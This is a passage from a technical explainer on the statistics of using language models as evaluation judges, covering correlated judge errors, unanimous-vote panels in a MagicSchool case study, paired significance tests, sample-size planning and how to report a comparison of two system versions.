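Repeated runs alone can't distinguish this recurring error from true quality, so a reliability coefficient computed from them counts the error as true variance. A judge can therefore have a reliability of 0.95 even if its errors are strongly correlated. A team needs gold labels to estimate ρ.

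A bias that is the same for every text doesn't appear in the formula, because a constant has no variance, and repeats don't remove it. Li and Ni similarly point out that when a prompt makes every question easier, neither averaging over more questions nor correcting for reliability removes the shift.

The formula also shows how many independent scores the average is worth:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

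Yang, Hou and Yang measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3, at which five votes provide barely more information than one. Using different models helps, but less than the number of judges suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so voting can't correct those. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item on average in the whole test.

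### Unanimous panels at MagicSchool

Some teams use a stricter rule than averaging and act on a verdict only if every run agrees. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, adopted this rule to reduce false alarms. The study covers 21 LLM judges that each check answers for one kind of failure, such as factual errors or unearned praise, and staff review the flagged answers. Most flags were wrong. A second model rechecked 140,000 of them and failed to confirm 94%. Separately, when a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, the judge's pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not become worse.

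The company ran most of the judges three to five times and flagged an answer only if every run failed it. It also chose the model separately for each judge and softened the instructions, for example by telling a judge to consider an answer as a whole instead of failing it for any one item on a list. After these changes, the number of flags on 2,482 artificial test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, and the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

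This design can't show how much the panels contributed to the drop in flags, because the company combined them with the other changes. The partial evidence suggests they were not the main cause. In an early test on three judges with unchanged instructions, running each judge three times instead of once cut flags by about 40%. A cut of that size for every judge would have left about 2,400 flags, but only 88 remained. Five judges still run only once, and one of these went from flagging 11.3% of cases to flagging none. Rohlfs and colleagues also think, based on their records, that the instructions mattered most.

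The panels can't have caused the rise in correct flags either, since requiring unanimity only removes flags. The company had made some instructions stricter about important failures, which could have caused the rise.

The 40% cut also suggests that the judges were repeating their mistakes. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of good answers at random on each run, it would fail the same answer three times in a row for only about one in 125,000 good answers. But in the early test, about 60% of the flags remained after two more runs.

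The precision figures are less certain than they look because staff checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, and had tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases. Requiring all five runs to agree can also miss real failures. A judge that catches a failure in 90% of independent runs will catch it in all five only 59% of the time. To guard against this, MagicSchool tested the new judges on 570 invented examples of severe failures, and they caught all of them. However, the examples were deliberately obvious, and one judge was tested on only 12, so its true detection rate for such failures could be as low as 74%.

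### Comparing two systems

Suppose the team wants to know whether a new version of its system writes better summaries than the old one. Both versions summarize the same 200 articles, and the judge scores each summary once without knowing which version wrote it. The old version averages 7.00 and the new one 7.25.

Some articles are harder to summarize than others, which affects both versions' scores. A paired test removes this effect by using the difference between the two scores for each article. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.34, their average has a standard error of 1.34/√200, or 0.095. The average gain is 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.44 and a p-value of 0.009. If each version's scores have a standard deviation of 1.7, an unpaired test would give a wider interval, from −0.08 to 0.58, and the team couldn't tell whether the versions differ.

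For pass-or-fail verdicts, McNemar's test makes the same comparison. It uses only the articles on which the two versions get different verdicts. If only the new version passes on 50 articles and only the old version passes on 30, the p-value is about 0.03, however many articles both versions pass.

To narrow the interval, the team can add articles or repeat the scoring. With n articles and K runs per summary, the variance of the average difference is

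$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_D + \frac{2\sigma^2_E}{K}\right)$$

where σ²_D is how much the real difference between the versions varies from article to article, and σ²_E is the judge's run-to-run noise. Say these are 1.0 and 0.4.

| Articles | Runs per summary | Scores needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | ±0.19 |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | ±0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±0.08 |

New articles reduce both terms and repeats reduce only one, so adding articles is always better for the same number of scores. With 200 articles, no number of repeats would bring the interval below ±0.14. Repeats make sense when new articles are expensive. If another article with its two summaries costs c times as much as one round of judging, the best number of runs is √(2σ²_E c/σ²_D), which is four when c = 20.

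If the team counted repeats as extra articles, it would underestimate the standard error. Treating five runs on 200 articles as 1,000 independent differences would give a standard error of 0.042 instead of the correct 0.076. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* warns against the same mistake with several judges, since ten judges' votes on 100 pairs of answers are not 1,000 independent observations.

The team should choose the sample size before the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 7.84 s²/δ² articles, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. A gain of 0.25 requires about 226 articles, and a gain of 0.10 requires about 1,400.

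These calculations assume a judge that is nearly always the same one. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments to see what happens when the conclusion is meant to hold for other judges too. The error variance of a system's average score is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

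for n_i items, n_j judges and n_r repeats. The second term comes from judges that favour particular systems, and only more judges can reduce it. On questions from MT-Bench, with six current models as the pool of judges, a single judge could not reach a reliability of 0.80 with any number of questions. Five judges could do so with 30 questions, scored three times each.

When the judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one, this term almost disappeared. But systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so the order of the answers needs balancing.

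Anand also collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench and found that all of them were smaller than the difference a single judge could reliably detect. That comparison is probably too harsh, because the detection limit comes from a pool of nine judges that includes a deliberately weak one, and it doesn't apply to a paper that only claims a gain under one named judge.

Wrong verdicts also make differences harder to detect. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2022) models a metric that passes a share t of good outputs and fails a share u of bad ones. The measured difference between two systems is then the real difference multiplied by t + u − 1. If both shares are 70%, a real difference of 10 points is measured as 4. With 1,000 outputs per system, the smallest real difference the metric can detect is roughly 10 points,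 compared with about 4 for perfect verdicts. Adding 100 human ratings to the 1,000 automated ones lowers the metric's limit from 10.9 points to 8.5. All this assumes that the metric makes the same kinds of error on both systems.

The winner can also depend on the test's settings. When Li and Ni compared two small models on science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led by 3.8 points with no worked examples in the prompt, and Qwen2-1.5B led by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the settings would have given Qwen a lead of 6.4 points and hidden the reversal. Li and Ni recommend calculating a separate interval for the score difference in each setting, and naming a winner only if all the intervals lie on the same side of zero.

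The team's report on its two versions could look like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Texts | 200 news articles, one summary from each version |
| Spread of scores | Standard deviation 1.7 for each version |
| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt and temperature; one run per summary |
| Run-to-run noise | Standard deviation 0.63, from scoring 50 summaries twice |
| Difference | +0.25, 95% interval 0.06 to 0.44, paired t-test, p = 0.009 |
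| Second judge, from another company | +0.15, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.35 |
| Other comparisons | None; the team chose the sample size and the test in advance |
| Agreement with people | Correlation of 0.6 with readers' ratings of 100 summaries |

The second judge's interval includes zero, so the team can report a gain under its usual judge but can't yet claim that the gain holds under other judges.
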